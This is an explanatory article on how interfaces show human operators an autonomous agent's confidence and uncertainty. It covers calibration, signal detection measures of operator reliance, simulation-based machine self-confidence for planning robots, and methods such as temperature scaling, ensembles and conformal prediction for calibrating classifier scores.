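# Showing an autonomous agent's uncertainty and confidence to human operators

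## What a confidence display shows and what it is for

A confidence display is any part of an interface that shows the person supervising an autonomous agent how likely the agent's output is to be right or its plan is to succeed. It can be a percentage, a word, a symbol on a map or a trend line. Designers add confidence displays to route planners, target classifiers, automated cars and other systems in which software recommends or acts but a human operator is responsible for the result.

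*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) gives a simple example of a confidence display. In its simulated task, an operator must send one of two unmanned vehicles to a search area. A map shows both vehicles, their routes, and symbols for conditions such as rain that may affect them. Each vehicle has figures for the time it needs to reach the area, how easily others could detect it, and the fuel it would burn. The weight of each figure changes from mission to mission. A decision aid (a system that recommends while a person makes the final choice) called the Recommender uses this information to rank the vehicles. It lists the one it ranks higher as Plan A and the other as Plan B. A short statement beside the recommendation describes the Recommender as "somewhat confident" or "highly confident". Operators learn in training that "somewhat"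 means 60% and "highly" means 90%. They have 25 seconds per mission to choose Plan A or Plan B.

### Why overall reliability is not enough

The Recommender has an overall reliability of 75%, meaning that it is right on 75% of all missions. An operator who accepts every recommendation will send the wrong vehicle on 25 missions in every 100. Rejecting every recommendation would be far worse. Checking each one by hand means redoing the weights and the weather effects within 25 seconds, which gives up much of the benefit of having an aid. Because the 75% figure applies equally to every recommendation, the operator can't use it to pick out the bad ones.

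Case-by-case confidence, the agent's estimate of how likely it is to be right in the present case, splits the average accuracy into a higher rate and a lower one. In this task the two labels appear about equally often. Of 100 recommendations, then, 50 are labeled "highly confident", and 45 of those are right. The other 50 are labeled "somewhat confident", and 30 of those are right. The total number right is still 75, but 20 of the 25 errors are among the "somewhat confident" recommendations. An operator with time to check only half the recommendations would cover 12 or 13 of the errors on average by choosing at random, and 20 by checking the "somewhat confident" half.

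This arithmetic holds only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that cases scored 60% turn out right 60% of the time. Operators can use the weaker label to focus their attention where errors are most common. The label alone doesn't justify rejecting a plan unseen, because a plan scored 60% is still more likely right than wrong. Rejecting all 50 would discard 30 good plans to avoid 20 bad ones.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work still draws on, defines temporal specificity as the degree to which a person's trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do, rather than its long-run average. A figure for overall reliability cannot support temporal specificity. Capability often changes with the situation; a planner may be excellent in clear weather and poor in fog, and an operator who knows only its average reliability will trust it too little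 in clear weather and too much in fog.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Interfaces present several different things under the heading of uncertainty, and an operator who takes one for another will draw the wrong conclusion.

Input uncertainty is doubt about the data or conditions the agent works from, such as a sensor position or the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a report from Australia's defence science agency, lists eleven types of uncertainty in information. They include how far a measurement departs from reality, how old it is, how complete it is, whether different reports agree, and how credible their source is. Uncertainty can arise when a sensor takes a measurement, when software processes it or merges it with other data, and when the data is displayed, for example when a map groups several objects under one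 icon to reduce clutter.

Uncertainty about a projected outcome concerns what will happen if the operator adopts the plan. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) gives the example of a navigation app, which shows one estimated time of arrival based on assumptions about road conditions and speed limits. The estimate has some likelihood of error, which the app usually doesn't show the driver.

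Confidence in the final output is the agent's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. In the example, that is how likely Plan A is to be the better of the two plans.

The three can vary independently. Suppose fog on the route of the vehicle in Plan A means it could take anything from 12 to 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle in Plan B needs 40 minutes and speed is nearly all that matters on this mission, the agent can be highly confident in Plan A despite the fog. If the vehicle in Plan B needs 16 minutes, the two plans are about equally likely to be the better choice. Conversely, an agent that leaves a patch of rain out of its calculation may have exact inputs and a narrow projected arrival time but still give the wrong answer. The Recommender goes wrong either by missing a relevant condition, as in this example, or by miscalculating a condition's effect.

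The word "confident" can also mislead operators. An agent might be 90% sure that Plan A is better than Plan B even though neither plan is likely to find anything in the search area. An operator who reads "highly confident" as "this will probably work" has mistaken the agent's confidence in its ranking for the plan's chance of success. It is reasonable to display either figure or both, but the wording has to make clear which is which.

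Tatasciore and colleagues give a practical reason for keeping input uncertainty separate from confidence in the output. A warning about fog casts doubt on one factor the agent considered, but several such conditions may interact, and the operator still has to work out whether the doubt is large enough to matter for the recommendation. A statement of confidence in the output saves the operator that step, so it can signal when to look closely, but it doesn't show the source of the doubt.

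Research on military interfaces often classes uncertainty with the agent's projections. One example is the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues set out for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Level 1 covers the agent's goals and proposed actions, level 2 its reasoning and constraints, and level 3 its projected outcomes, including the likelihood of success and any uncertainty about the projections. Tatasciore and colleagues treat confidence in the final advice separately, because it is a statistical statement that does not explain how the agent works and can be shown with little or much of the other information.

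### Trust and reliance

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the operator's behaviour of accepting an agent's output or leaving it in control. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording what operators choose.

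Trust influences whether an operator relies on an agent but does not determine it. Lee and See place trust in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to actions. Other factors can intervene along the way, such as workload, lack of time or the operator's confidence in their own ability. An operator who doubts the Recommender may still accept Plan A because the 25 seconds are nearly up. Another may trust the Recommender but choose Plan B after reading the map and reaching a firm view.

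A rise in trust is therefore weak evidence that a confidence display works. Chen and colleagues make this point about transparency in general, arguing that showing the operator more about an unreliable agent ought to lower trust. The proper aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting the agent's output when it is right and rejecting or checking it when it is wrong. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that researchers treat trust calibration and appropriate reliance as distinct concepts but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the AI's predictions. When a study reports "trust", it helps to check whether the researchers asked operators what they thought or only recorded what they did.

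### Reading hit rates, rejections, sensitivity and bias

An operator can accept or reject a recommendation that is either right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. Their names come from signal detection theory, a model of how observers tell a signal from noise. Accepting right advice is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss. Rejecting wrong advice is a correct rejection, and accepting it is a false alarm, even though there may be no actual alarm. Automation researchers also call the miss "disuse" and the false alarm "misuse". Chen and colleagues add a fifth outcome, in which the operator rightly overrides bad advice but replaces it with another mistake. That cannot happen with the Recommender, because Plan B is right whenever Plan A is wrong.

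The table shows three imaginary operators who each receive the same 100 recommendations, 75 right and 25 wrong.

| | Agreeable operator | Sceptical operator | Discerning operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (hits) | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Right advice rejected (misses) | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejections) | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong advice accepted (false alarms) | 15 | 5 | 5 |
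| Hit rate | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Correct rejection rate | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.68 |
| Bias (c) | −0.55 | +0.55 | 0 |
| Correct final choices | 70 | 50 | 80 |

The hit rate is the share of the 75 right recommendations that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of the 25 wrong ones that the operator rejects. Neither rate means much alone, because an operator can get a 100% hit rate by accepting everything, or a 100% correct rejection rate by rejecting everything.

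Sensitivity and bias separate two reasons why the rates might change. The theory supposes that each recommendation looks more or less convincing to the operator, and that the operator accepts whatever passes some threshold. Right recommendations look more convincing on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, gives the usual formulas, which assume that both groups have the same spread. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false alarm rate (100% minus the correct rejection rate), the paper's equations are:

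d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. The agreeable operator's hit rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 60% have z values of 0.84 and 0.25. Their difference, 0.59, is d′, and half their sum with the sign reversed, −0.55, is c. A d′ of zero would mean that the operator accepts wrong advice as often as right advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond AI advice* that a person with a negative c tends to accept advice whatever its quality, while a person with a positive c tends to reject it.

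The sceptical operator's correct rejection rate is 80%, twice the agreeable operator's 40%, but their d′ is the same. The sceptical operator has a higher threshold for accepting any plan, and so also rejects 45 good plans where the agreeable operator rejects 15. Correct final choices fall from 70 to 50. A designer who looked only at the correct rejection rate might wrongly conclude that the sceptical operator had learned to spot errors. Only the discerning operator is better at telling right advice from wrong, catching as many errors as the sceptical operator while keeping as many good plans as the agreeable one.

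A confidence display can produce this kind of shift from one mission to the next. An operator might behave like the agreeable operator when the label is "highly confident" and like the sceptical operator when it is "somewhat confident". This operator is acting on the label, but d′ is still 0.59 within each set of missions, so the operator is no better at finding the bad plans among those that share a label. If an analyst pools all 100 missions, d′ rises to about 0.94, because the label separates some of the bad plans from the good ones. The operator makes 66 correct final choices, fewer than the agreeable operator makes with no label. Interpreting a published d′ therefore requires knowing whether it describes missions under one label or all missions together, and whether the final choices also improved.

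A c of zero is not always ideal either. In Berger and colleagues' mathematical model, a neutral bias is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and a bias towards acceptance is better when the AI is more accurate. They assume that nobody abandons a judgement the AI shares, so their rates cover only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, and a hit means that the person then adopted correct advice. These hit rates are lower than rates over all recommendations, such as those in the table, so the two are not directly comparable.

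The formulas can't be used for an operator who accepts everything, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. Tatasciore and colleagues use a standard correction that replaces a rate of 100% with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases, and a rate of 0% with 0.5/n. With 75 right and 25 wrong recommendations, the correction gives an operator who accepts all of them a d′ of about 0.42, only because the two groups differ in size. A small d′ from people who almost never reject advice may therefore not reflect any skill in telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

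All these measures also require knowing which recommendations were right. Benk and Sokol argue that this works for well-defined problems but not for many real decisions, where the goals themselves may be unsettled. In their example, a hiker takes a path that was correctly recommended as the shorter one, finds no shelter there from a storm, and gets hurt. The vehicle task avoids this problem because the researchers fix the weights and can compute the better plan. On a real mission, the commander sends one vehicle, and usually nobody finds out how the other would have done.

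## How a planning agent estimates its own chance of success

Many planning agents estimate their confidence by simulation. Before the mission starts, the software runs its plan many times in a model of the task and compares the outcomes with the minimum the operator would accept. This method needs no record of earlier missions, so it suits one-off tasks, but its accuracy depends on how well the model represents the task.

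### From a model of the task to a set of outcomes

Much of this research describes the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of acting step by step when the result of each action is partly random. An MDP has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and a number, called the reward, that scores each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

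*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an autonomous truck that delivers doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The state consists of the positions of the truck and the gang. At each step the truck can go straight, turn, go back or stay put. The reward is −100 for every step on the road, −1,000 if the gang catches the truck and +1,000 if the truck arrives. A human supervisor, who can't steer the truck, decides whether to go ahead with the delivery or cancel it.

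A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The solver is the algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. It can find this policy exactly in a small road network, but usually has to approximate it in a large one, for example by considering only a limited number of steps ahead.

The software then simulates the policy. It starts from the initial state, takes the action the policy gives, draws the next state at random according to the model's probabilities, adds the reward, and repeats until the run ends. The total rewards from many runs form a distribution. In one version of the truck problem, 10,000 runs of the best possible policy fell into two clusters, deliveries and captures, with captures slightly more common. Because no better policy existed, the low confidence reflected a hard task rather than a fault in the planning.

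The average total reward, which the solver already tries to maximize, is a poor number to show the operator because it hides the spread of outcomes. When the outcomes form two clusters, the average may fall between them, at a value that never occurs. Designers also adjust reward values until the agent behaves well, so the numbers mean little to anyone else.

### From outcomes to a confidence statement

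The software needs a minimum acceptable outcome to turn the distribution into a statement of confidence. Someone outside the agent, such as the operator or the organization that runs the mission, has to set it. For the truck, a threshold of 0 total reward means arriving within about 10 steps without capture, because ten steps at −100 each cancel the +1,000 for arriving.

The score that Israelsen and colleagues call outcome assessment weighs the results above the threshold against those below it. The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average amount by which runs exceed the threshold, counting runs below it as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average amount by which runs fall short, counting runs above it as zero. In its simplest form the score is:

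outcome assessment = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

It is −1 if every run falls short, +1 if every run exceeds the threshold, and 0 if gains and shortfalls balance.

Suppose 80 of 100 simulated runs end at +60 and 20 end at −100, with a threshold of 0. The UPM is 0.80 × 60 = 48, and the LPM is 0.20 × 100 = 20. The score is (48 − 20) / (48 + 20) = 28/68, or about 0.41.

The interface can show this number or translate it into words. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) used "very bad" for scores below −0.75, "bad" up to −0.25, "fair" up to 0.25, "good" up to 0.75 and "very good" above that. In the example, the operator would read that the robot has "good confidence" in navigating to the goal.

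An operator could easily mistake the score for a probability of success. The table applies the formula and these labels to the example and three variations.

| Simulated runs | Threshold | Runs that meet the threshold | UPM | LPM | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 at +60, 20 at −100 | 0 | 80% | 48 | 20 | 0.41 | good |
| 80 at +10, 20 at −100 | 0 | 80% | 8 | 20 | −0.43 | bad |
| 20 at +240, 80 at −25 | 0 | 20% | 48 | 20 | 0.41 | good |
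| 80 at +60, 20 at −100 | +50 | 80% | 8 | 30 | −0.58 | bad |

A plan that meets the threshold in 80% of runs can be rated "good" or "bad", depending on how large the gains are and where the threshold lies. A plan that falls short in 80% of runs can still be rated "good" if its rare successes are valuable enough. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and stress that machine self-confidence differs from the likelihood of success. They also describe a version that ignores the size of gains and losses and gives only the odds of meeting the threshold, which are 80 to 20 for the first plan. If the operator only wants to know whether the robot will arrive, those odds, or the plain figure of 80%, are easier to interpret and to check against results.

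Anyone recalculating the scores should use the formula above. The version printed in the 2022 study never goes below zero when the threshold is 0, so it cannot produce the labels "bad" and "very bad", although the study reports results for tasks with both labels.

### The five factors of machine self-confidence

The idea of displaying an agent's confidence in itself is older than this formula. In 2015, Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues proposed a "trust annunciator panel", named after the panels of status lights in a cockpit, to show operators how confident an autonomous system was that it could meet its mission's goals. According to Israelsen and colleagues, designers had to hand-code the panel's values for each system, using their own expertise.

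Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) replaces those hand-coded values with calculations from the agent's own planning process. It divides self-confidence into five factors:

- Outcome assessment asks whether the chosen policy is likely to give acceptable results.
- Solver quality asks whether the policy is close to what a better solver would have found.
- Model quality asks whether the real world behaves as the agent's model predicts.
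- Alignment quality asks whether the states, actions and rewards in the model express what the user wants.
- Past experience asks how the agent, or others like it, performed on similar tasks.

The factors depend on one another. An outcome assessment means little if the policy is poor, and neither it nor solver quality means much if the model is wrong. In one test, Israelsen and colleagues simulated the truck with a policy that the solver had not finished computing. Every run ended below zero, so the outcome assessment was −1. The score was correct for this policy, but a supervisor who saw only that score could blame the road network when the solver needed more computing time.

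Solver quality addresses this problem by comparing the agent's solver with a trusted one that uses more time or memory. Running the trusted solver before every mission would use the time or memory that the agent's solver is meant to save, so a second model learns from earlier problems to predict the rewards the trusted solver would have earned. For the truck, this model was trained on 341 randomly generated road networks. The comparison matters because a solver good enough for one task may fail on another. In a network of 13 intersections, solvers that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead all did about equally well. In a network of 45 intersections, solvers that looked 7 or 10 steps ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 steps ahead.

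Israelsen and colleagues fully develop only outcome assessment and solver quality. Alignment quality is especially hard to assess because it requires testing whether the model leaves out something the user cares about. The framework also does not specify how to combine the factors for display. An interface could list them all or show only the worst, but if it showed only the worst, the operator would know that something is doubtful without knowing what.

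### What happened when operators saw the reports

In the 2022 study, Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Craters ended the task immediately. Debris threw the robot off course only when it was driving itself. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the areas it had already explored. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control or abort the mission at any time.

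For each layout, the software ran 100 simulations and displayed the outcome assessment as a sentence above the map. Some participants received these informed reports. Others received reports with a randomly chosen label, to simulate a robot that assesses itself poorly. Everyone also did a set of tasks with no report. Separately, some participants worked with a robot that drove well and others with one that made many random moves.

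Participants began each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting, and 0.1 for each manual move. A participant choosing between aborting and letting the robot drive itself should therefore have aborted only if the chance of failure was above 60%. Making 30 manual moves, roughly the length of the grid, lost a participant as many points as aborting.

Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none (Cramér's V = 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1). Participants also aborted more missions when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures were probably missions they gave up. The test covered successes, failures and aborted missions together, so it does not show that more robots reached the goal. It also treated 904 tasks as independent although each participant contributed several, which tends to overstate certainty.

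Participants rated their trust in the robot's capability and reliability slightly higher with informed reports, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both ratings rose by at least one standard deviation when the robot drove well. The reports did change how much participants relied on the robot. They drove more of the route themselves when the label was "bad" or "very bad" and left more to the robot when it was "good" or "very good". Lee and See's account predicts this separation between trust and reliance, and a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in reliance.

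Participants also tended to follow the reports whether they were accurate or random, which suggests that they did not learn within a few tasks which robots assessed themselves badly. The main comparison of outcomes left out the random reports, so it can't separate the benefit of the information from the benefit of a general prompt to be careful.

Israelsen and colleagues describe a similar experiment with 255 online participants, who approved or cancelled deliveries by the doughnut truck. The penalty was heavy for approving a run that ended in capture and light for cancelling. Participants who saw both outcome assessment and solver quality completed more deliveries on average than the other groups, and reported slightly higher trust. This result is stronger evidence of better decisions, because a supervisor could not complete more deliveries by cancelling more.

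### Updating the estimate during a mission

An estimate made before departure goes out of date when conditions change. Repeating the simulations continuously would keep it current but may take more computing power than a robot has. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) proposed a compromise called event-triggered outcome assessment, in which the agent repeats the simulations only when something unexpected happens.

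The trigger compares each new observation with what the earlier simulations predicted for that moment. The software computes a surprise index, which is the total probability, under the model, of all results less likely than the one observed. Suppose the simulations put the robot 10 metres along its route after 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 metre and a bell-shaped spread. The index is about 0.32 if the robot is at 9 metres and about 0.046 if it is at 8 metres. With a trigger threshold of 0.05, only the second position would make the software run new simulations from the robot's actual position and report the result.

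The 2023 paper tested this with a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three goals and made 100 attempts per condition. When the map was accurate and nothing moved, a single assessment at the start worked as well as event-triggered updates, and both beat a random choice of goal. When the obstacles moved after the tenth step without the robot's knowledge, event-triggered updates led to significantly more deliveries than the single assessment. The robot used its own confidence to choose a new goal, and no human took part.

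*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) applied the method to a real wheeled robot and used the surprise index, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure the quality of the robot's model. The index averaged 0.91 when the model included sandbags lying across the robot's path, 0.60 when the model left them out, and 0.26 when an unexpected box blocked the way.

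Checking for surprise took about 3 milliseconds, but in the simulated trials each new outcome assessment took about 46 seconds on average, even with only 10 simulated runs. That is a long wait for advice when the robot's target was to finish within 60 seconds of driving. A more sensitive trigger kept the confidence figure closer to the truth but used more computing time. It also means more messages to the operator, who may not want to be interrupted for every small surprise.

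The paper ends with ten demonstration runs in which a box blocked the robot's path. The robot stopped, ran its simulations and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it around the box and handed back control, and the robot then reported "very good confidence". The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstration shows that the system works end to end but is little evidence of how other operators would use it.

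### Confident answers from a wrong model

The main weakness of this approach is that the simulations run inside the agent's own model. If the model is wrong, they can produce a confident but wrong estimate. In one of the simulated trials by Conlon and colleagues, a wall blocked the route from the start, so the robot could not reach the goal by itself. The robot's model did not include the wall, and its confidence started high. About 40 seconds into the drive, once the robot had detected the wall, its confidence fell almost to zero.

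Running more simulations does not correct errors in the model. In the worked example, an estimate of 80% from 100 runs has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and 10,000 runs would reduce that to 0.4 points. But the standard error only measures how precisely the software has estimated the success rate in the model. If debris missing from the map makes the real robot fail 60% of the time, the correct score is −0.43, or "bad". The display would still show "good", and the extra runs would make the wrong figure look more exact.

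The 2022 online study may be an example of this. Its paper describes the 100 simulations as runs of the intended policy and doesn't mention the random moves that some of the robots made. If the simulations left those moves out, even the "informed" reports were too optimistic for the robots that drove badly.

Event-triggered updates help when the robot can identify what has changed. In the live tests, the box carried a printed tag that the robot's camera could read, so the software could add a matching box to its model before running new simulations. Hazards that the sensors can't identify are harder to handle. Rough ground, for example, may slow the robot enough to trigger an update, but the new simulations will still run in a model without rough ground. They will account for the time already lost but not for the delays ahead, so the outcome assessment could stay high while model quality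 is low. This is a good reason to show the operator both figures, as the interface in the demonstration did.

*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) applied outcome assessment to a simulated surveillance drone whose world model is a neural network trained on the drone's own experience. The scores captured changes in the drone's ability to meet its mission goals, including in different weather. However, such a network can be unreliable in conditions that its training data did not cover, and operators of small drones may have too little training to notice. The paper cites one military model whose operators need only ten days of training.

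*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), a short overview of FaMSeC, states that people can rely on a robot's self-assessment only if it reflects how well the robot's models, data and assumptions fit the task. Testing this requires comparing predictions with outcomes. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A robot that always predicts an 80% chance of success and succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.16. If it succeeds only 40% of the time, it scores 0.40. The outcomes have to come from real missions or from a simulator that is independent of the agent's model, since otherwise the test would repeat any errors in that model.

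### Models that learn where another model fails

A different approach is to estimate confidence from a record of past errors. Cognitive Shadow, a decision aid from researchers in Canada, learns to imitate the decisions of human experts. Its developers have added "meta-models", second models that use patterns in the first model's mistakes to predict where it will be reliable. For example, if the first model often misjudges ships whose tracking signal is off, the second model could assign low confidence to the next such ship, even if the first model's own score is high. This approach doesn't require simulating the mission, but the second model needs many past cases with known answers, and it has little relevant data when a situation is new.

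Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) plan to use this in a maritime task, but there are no results yet on whether it helps operators there. Their paper, *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, reports baseline data from 35 participants, mostly students, who worked without the aid. In each 12-minute scenario, they classified 30 vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect by counting warning signs, which changed as the scenario went on.

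Average accuracy in the three main scenarios was between 77% and 85%. Participants leaned towards the less threatening answer. When they called a vessel suspect, they were right at least 93% of the time, but they missed between 25% and 40% of suspect vessels. An aid trained only to imitate these decisions might learn the same tendency. A second model with access to the correct answers could in principle flag the cases where that happens.

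Schulze and colleagues plan to add the aid's recommendations in the next phase of the study and a confidence value for each recommendation in the phase after that.

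## Whether classifier confidence scores match how often the classifier is right

An image or sensor classifier has no plan to simulate. Its percentage comes from the calculation that picks the label. For each image, a neural network computes one number per class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1:

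score for class k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the logit for class k, and the sum runs over all the network's classes. Suppose the network gives an image the logits 4 for truck, 2 for tank and 1 for car. The scores are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, and the interface shows "truck, 84%".

This formula does not take into account how often the network is right. Doubling every logit would leave the label as "truck" but raise the score to 98%. The size of the logits depends on training, which penalizes the network for giving the correct label a low probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes how this inflates scores. Once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can reduce the penalty further only by raising its confidence. In one of the paper's training runs, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while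 the quality of the probabilities got worse.

The scores also have to add up to 100% over the classes the network was trained on. A network trained only on trucks, tanks and cars will divide the full 100% among them even when the image shows a bus.

### Measuring the gap

To check calibration, a tester needs cases with known answers that the classifier did not train on. A reliability diagram groups these cases by confidence score and plots each group's accuracy against its average score. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.

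Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average absolute difference between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group. The table shows the calculation for 100 invented detections.

| Score | Detections | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 10 points | 0.06 |
| 75% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 15 points | 0.03 |
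| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points | 0.02 |
| All | 100 | 75 | 75% | | ECE = 0.11 |

ECE doesn't show whether each gap comes from overconfidence or underconfidence. The average score here is 82% and the accuracy is 75%, so the classifier is overconfident by 7 points overall, but it is underconfident in the lowest group. A tester should report the signed difference as well.

ECE also depends on how the tester groups predictions. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn that this makes ECE sensitive to small test sets. As an alternative, they point to the Brier score, which averages squared errors and needs no grouping.

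### A calibrated score can be useless

A classifier that scores every case 75% and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But its scores have no discrimination, meaning that they do not separate right outputs from wrong ones, so they are no more useful to the operator than the classifier's overall reliability.

The Brier score reflects both properties. As Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) explain in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, it breaks down into three parts:

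Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each score group departs from the overall accuracy, so it is higher when the scores better separate right answers from wrong ones. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a higher value is worse. The table compares three classifiers that are each right on 75 of 100 cases.

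| Scores | ECE | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| The 100 invented detections | 0.11 | 0.1875 | 0.0150 | 0.0125 | 0.1850 |
| Half at 90%, half at 60%, both accurate | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.1650 |

A tester who chose by ECE alone would prefer the constant 75% to the invented detections, although the detections single out a group that is right 85% of the time. The last row has the lowest Brier score and the same scores as the Recommender.

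Brier scores from different papers are often not comparable. The figures here measure only whether the chosen label was right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) adds up the squared errors over all classes, giving a range from 0 to 2, while Ovadia and colleagues divide that sum by the number of classes.

A detector draws a box around each object it finds, so checking its confidence also requires a rule for which boxes count as right. The usual rule requires the drawn box and the true box to overlap by at least half of their combined area. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) shows that this rule works poorly for people in infrared images from drones, who may be only 4 pixels wide and 12 high. A box of the right size that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically has an overlap of only 0.30, so the rule counts it as wrong. Of the detections that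 failed the rule with no other person nearby, 84% passed a test based on distance. The detector's calibration error was between 0.065 and 0.069, depending on how strongly people stood out from the background. Training the detector to match its confidence to the overlap rule increased the error in every group.

### Repairing the scores

**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by the same number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, logits of 8, 4 and 2 become 4, 2 and 1, and the top score drops from 98% to 84%. The top-scoring label stays the same, so accuracy does too. A tester chooses the T that gives the correct labels the highest overall probability on a set of cases kept out of training. A few hundred labeled cases can be enough; Lehmann and colleagues used 400.

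In the 2017 tests, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. It still works on newer networks, which can be underconfident rather than overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner found that recent models were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86% of the time, and temperature scaling cut its ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%.

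Results from other sensors are similar. In *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Kim (2025) compared conventional calibration methods on radar images of military vehicles. Temperature scaling was the most consistent, while the others improved calibration little and sometimes made it worse. In *MUSE* (2026), which classifies millimetre-wave radio signals, temperature scaling lowered ECE by 45% to 70% across four datasets.

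Temperature scaling does little to help confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. With two classes, it cannot change how the scores rank the cases, so a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one will still score higher.

**Ensembles** can change that order. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, usually trained on the same data from different random starting points. Suppose the only classes are tank and truck, and three of five networks score an image 95% tank while the other two score it 95% truck. The ensemble classifies the image as a tank with only 59% confidence because the networks disagree.

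An ensemble needs no extra labeled data, but it requires training several networks and running them all on the vehicle or ground station. Ovadia and colleagues got most of the benefit with five networks. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, including classifying medical scans and ordinary photographs. In their tests, ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and changed data, and worked best when the members were foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of images) adapted to the task.

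**Conformal prediction** replaces the single label with a set of labels. A tester chooses how often the set may miss the true class, say 10% of the time, and collects labeled calibration cases. For each case, the software subtracts the true class's softmax score from 1, so a high result means the network did badly. With 99 cases and a 10% miss rate, the 90th smallest result becomes the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.92, the set for a new image includes every class with a score of at least 8%. The image scored 84.4% truck, 11.4% tank and 4.2% car would produce the set "truck or tank".

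If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true class. This guarantee doesn't require calibrated softmax scores, though poor scores lead to larger sets. In *MUSE*, sets aimed at 90% coverage contained the true class 89% of the time and averaged 1.24 labels.

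The same method gives ranges for numerical estimates. *Machine Learning in Acoustics* (2025) uses it to put an interval around the estimated direction of a sound source, and the interval widens as noise increases.

Coverage of 90% is an average over all cases. If 90 of every 100 images are easy and 10 are hard, sets that cover 95% of the easy images and 45% of the hard ones meet the target. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) found this pattern in a test where 10% of the images were corrupted. Standard conformal sets covered 90% of images overall, but less than 90% of those where the classifier was least reliable. An operator therefore can't assume that a set with one label is 90% certain to be correct.

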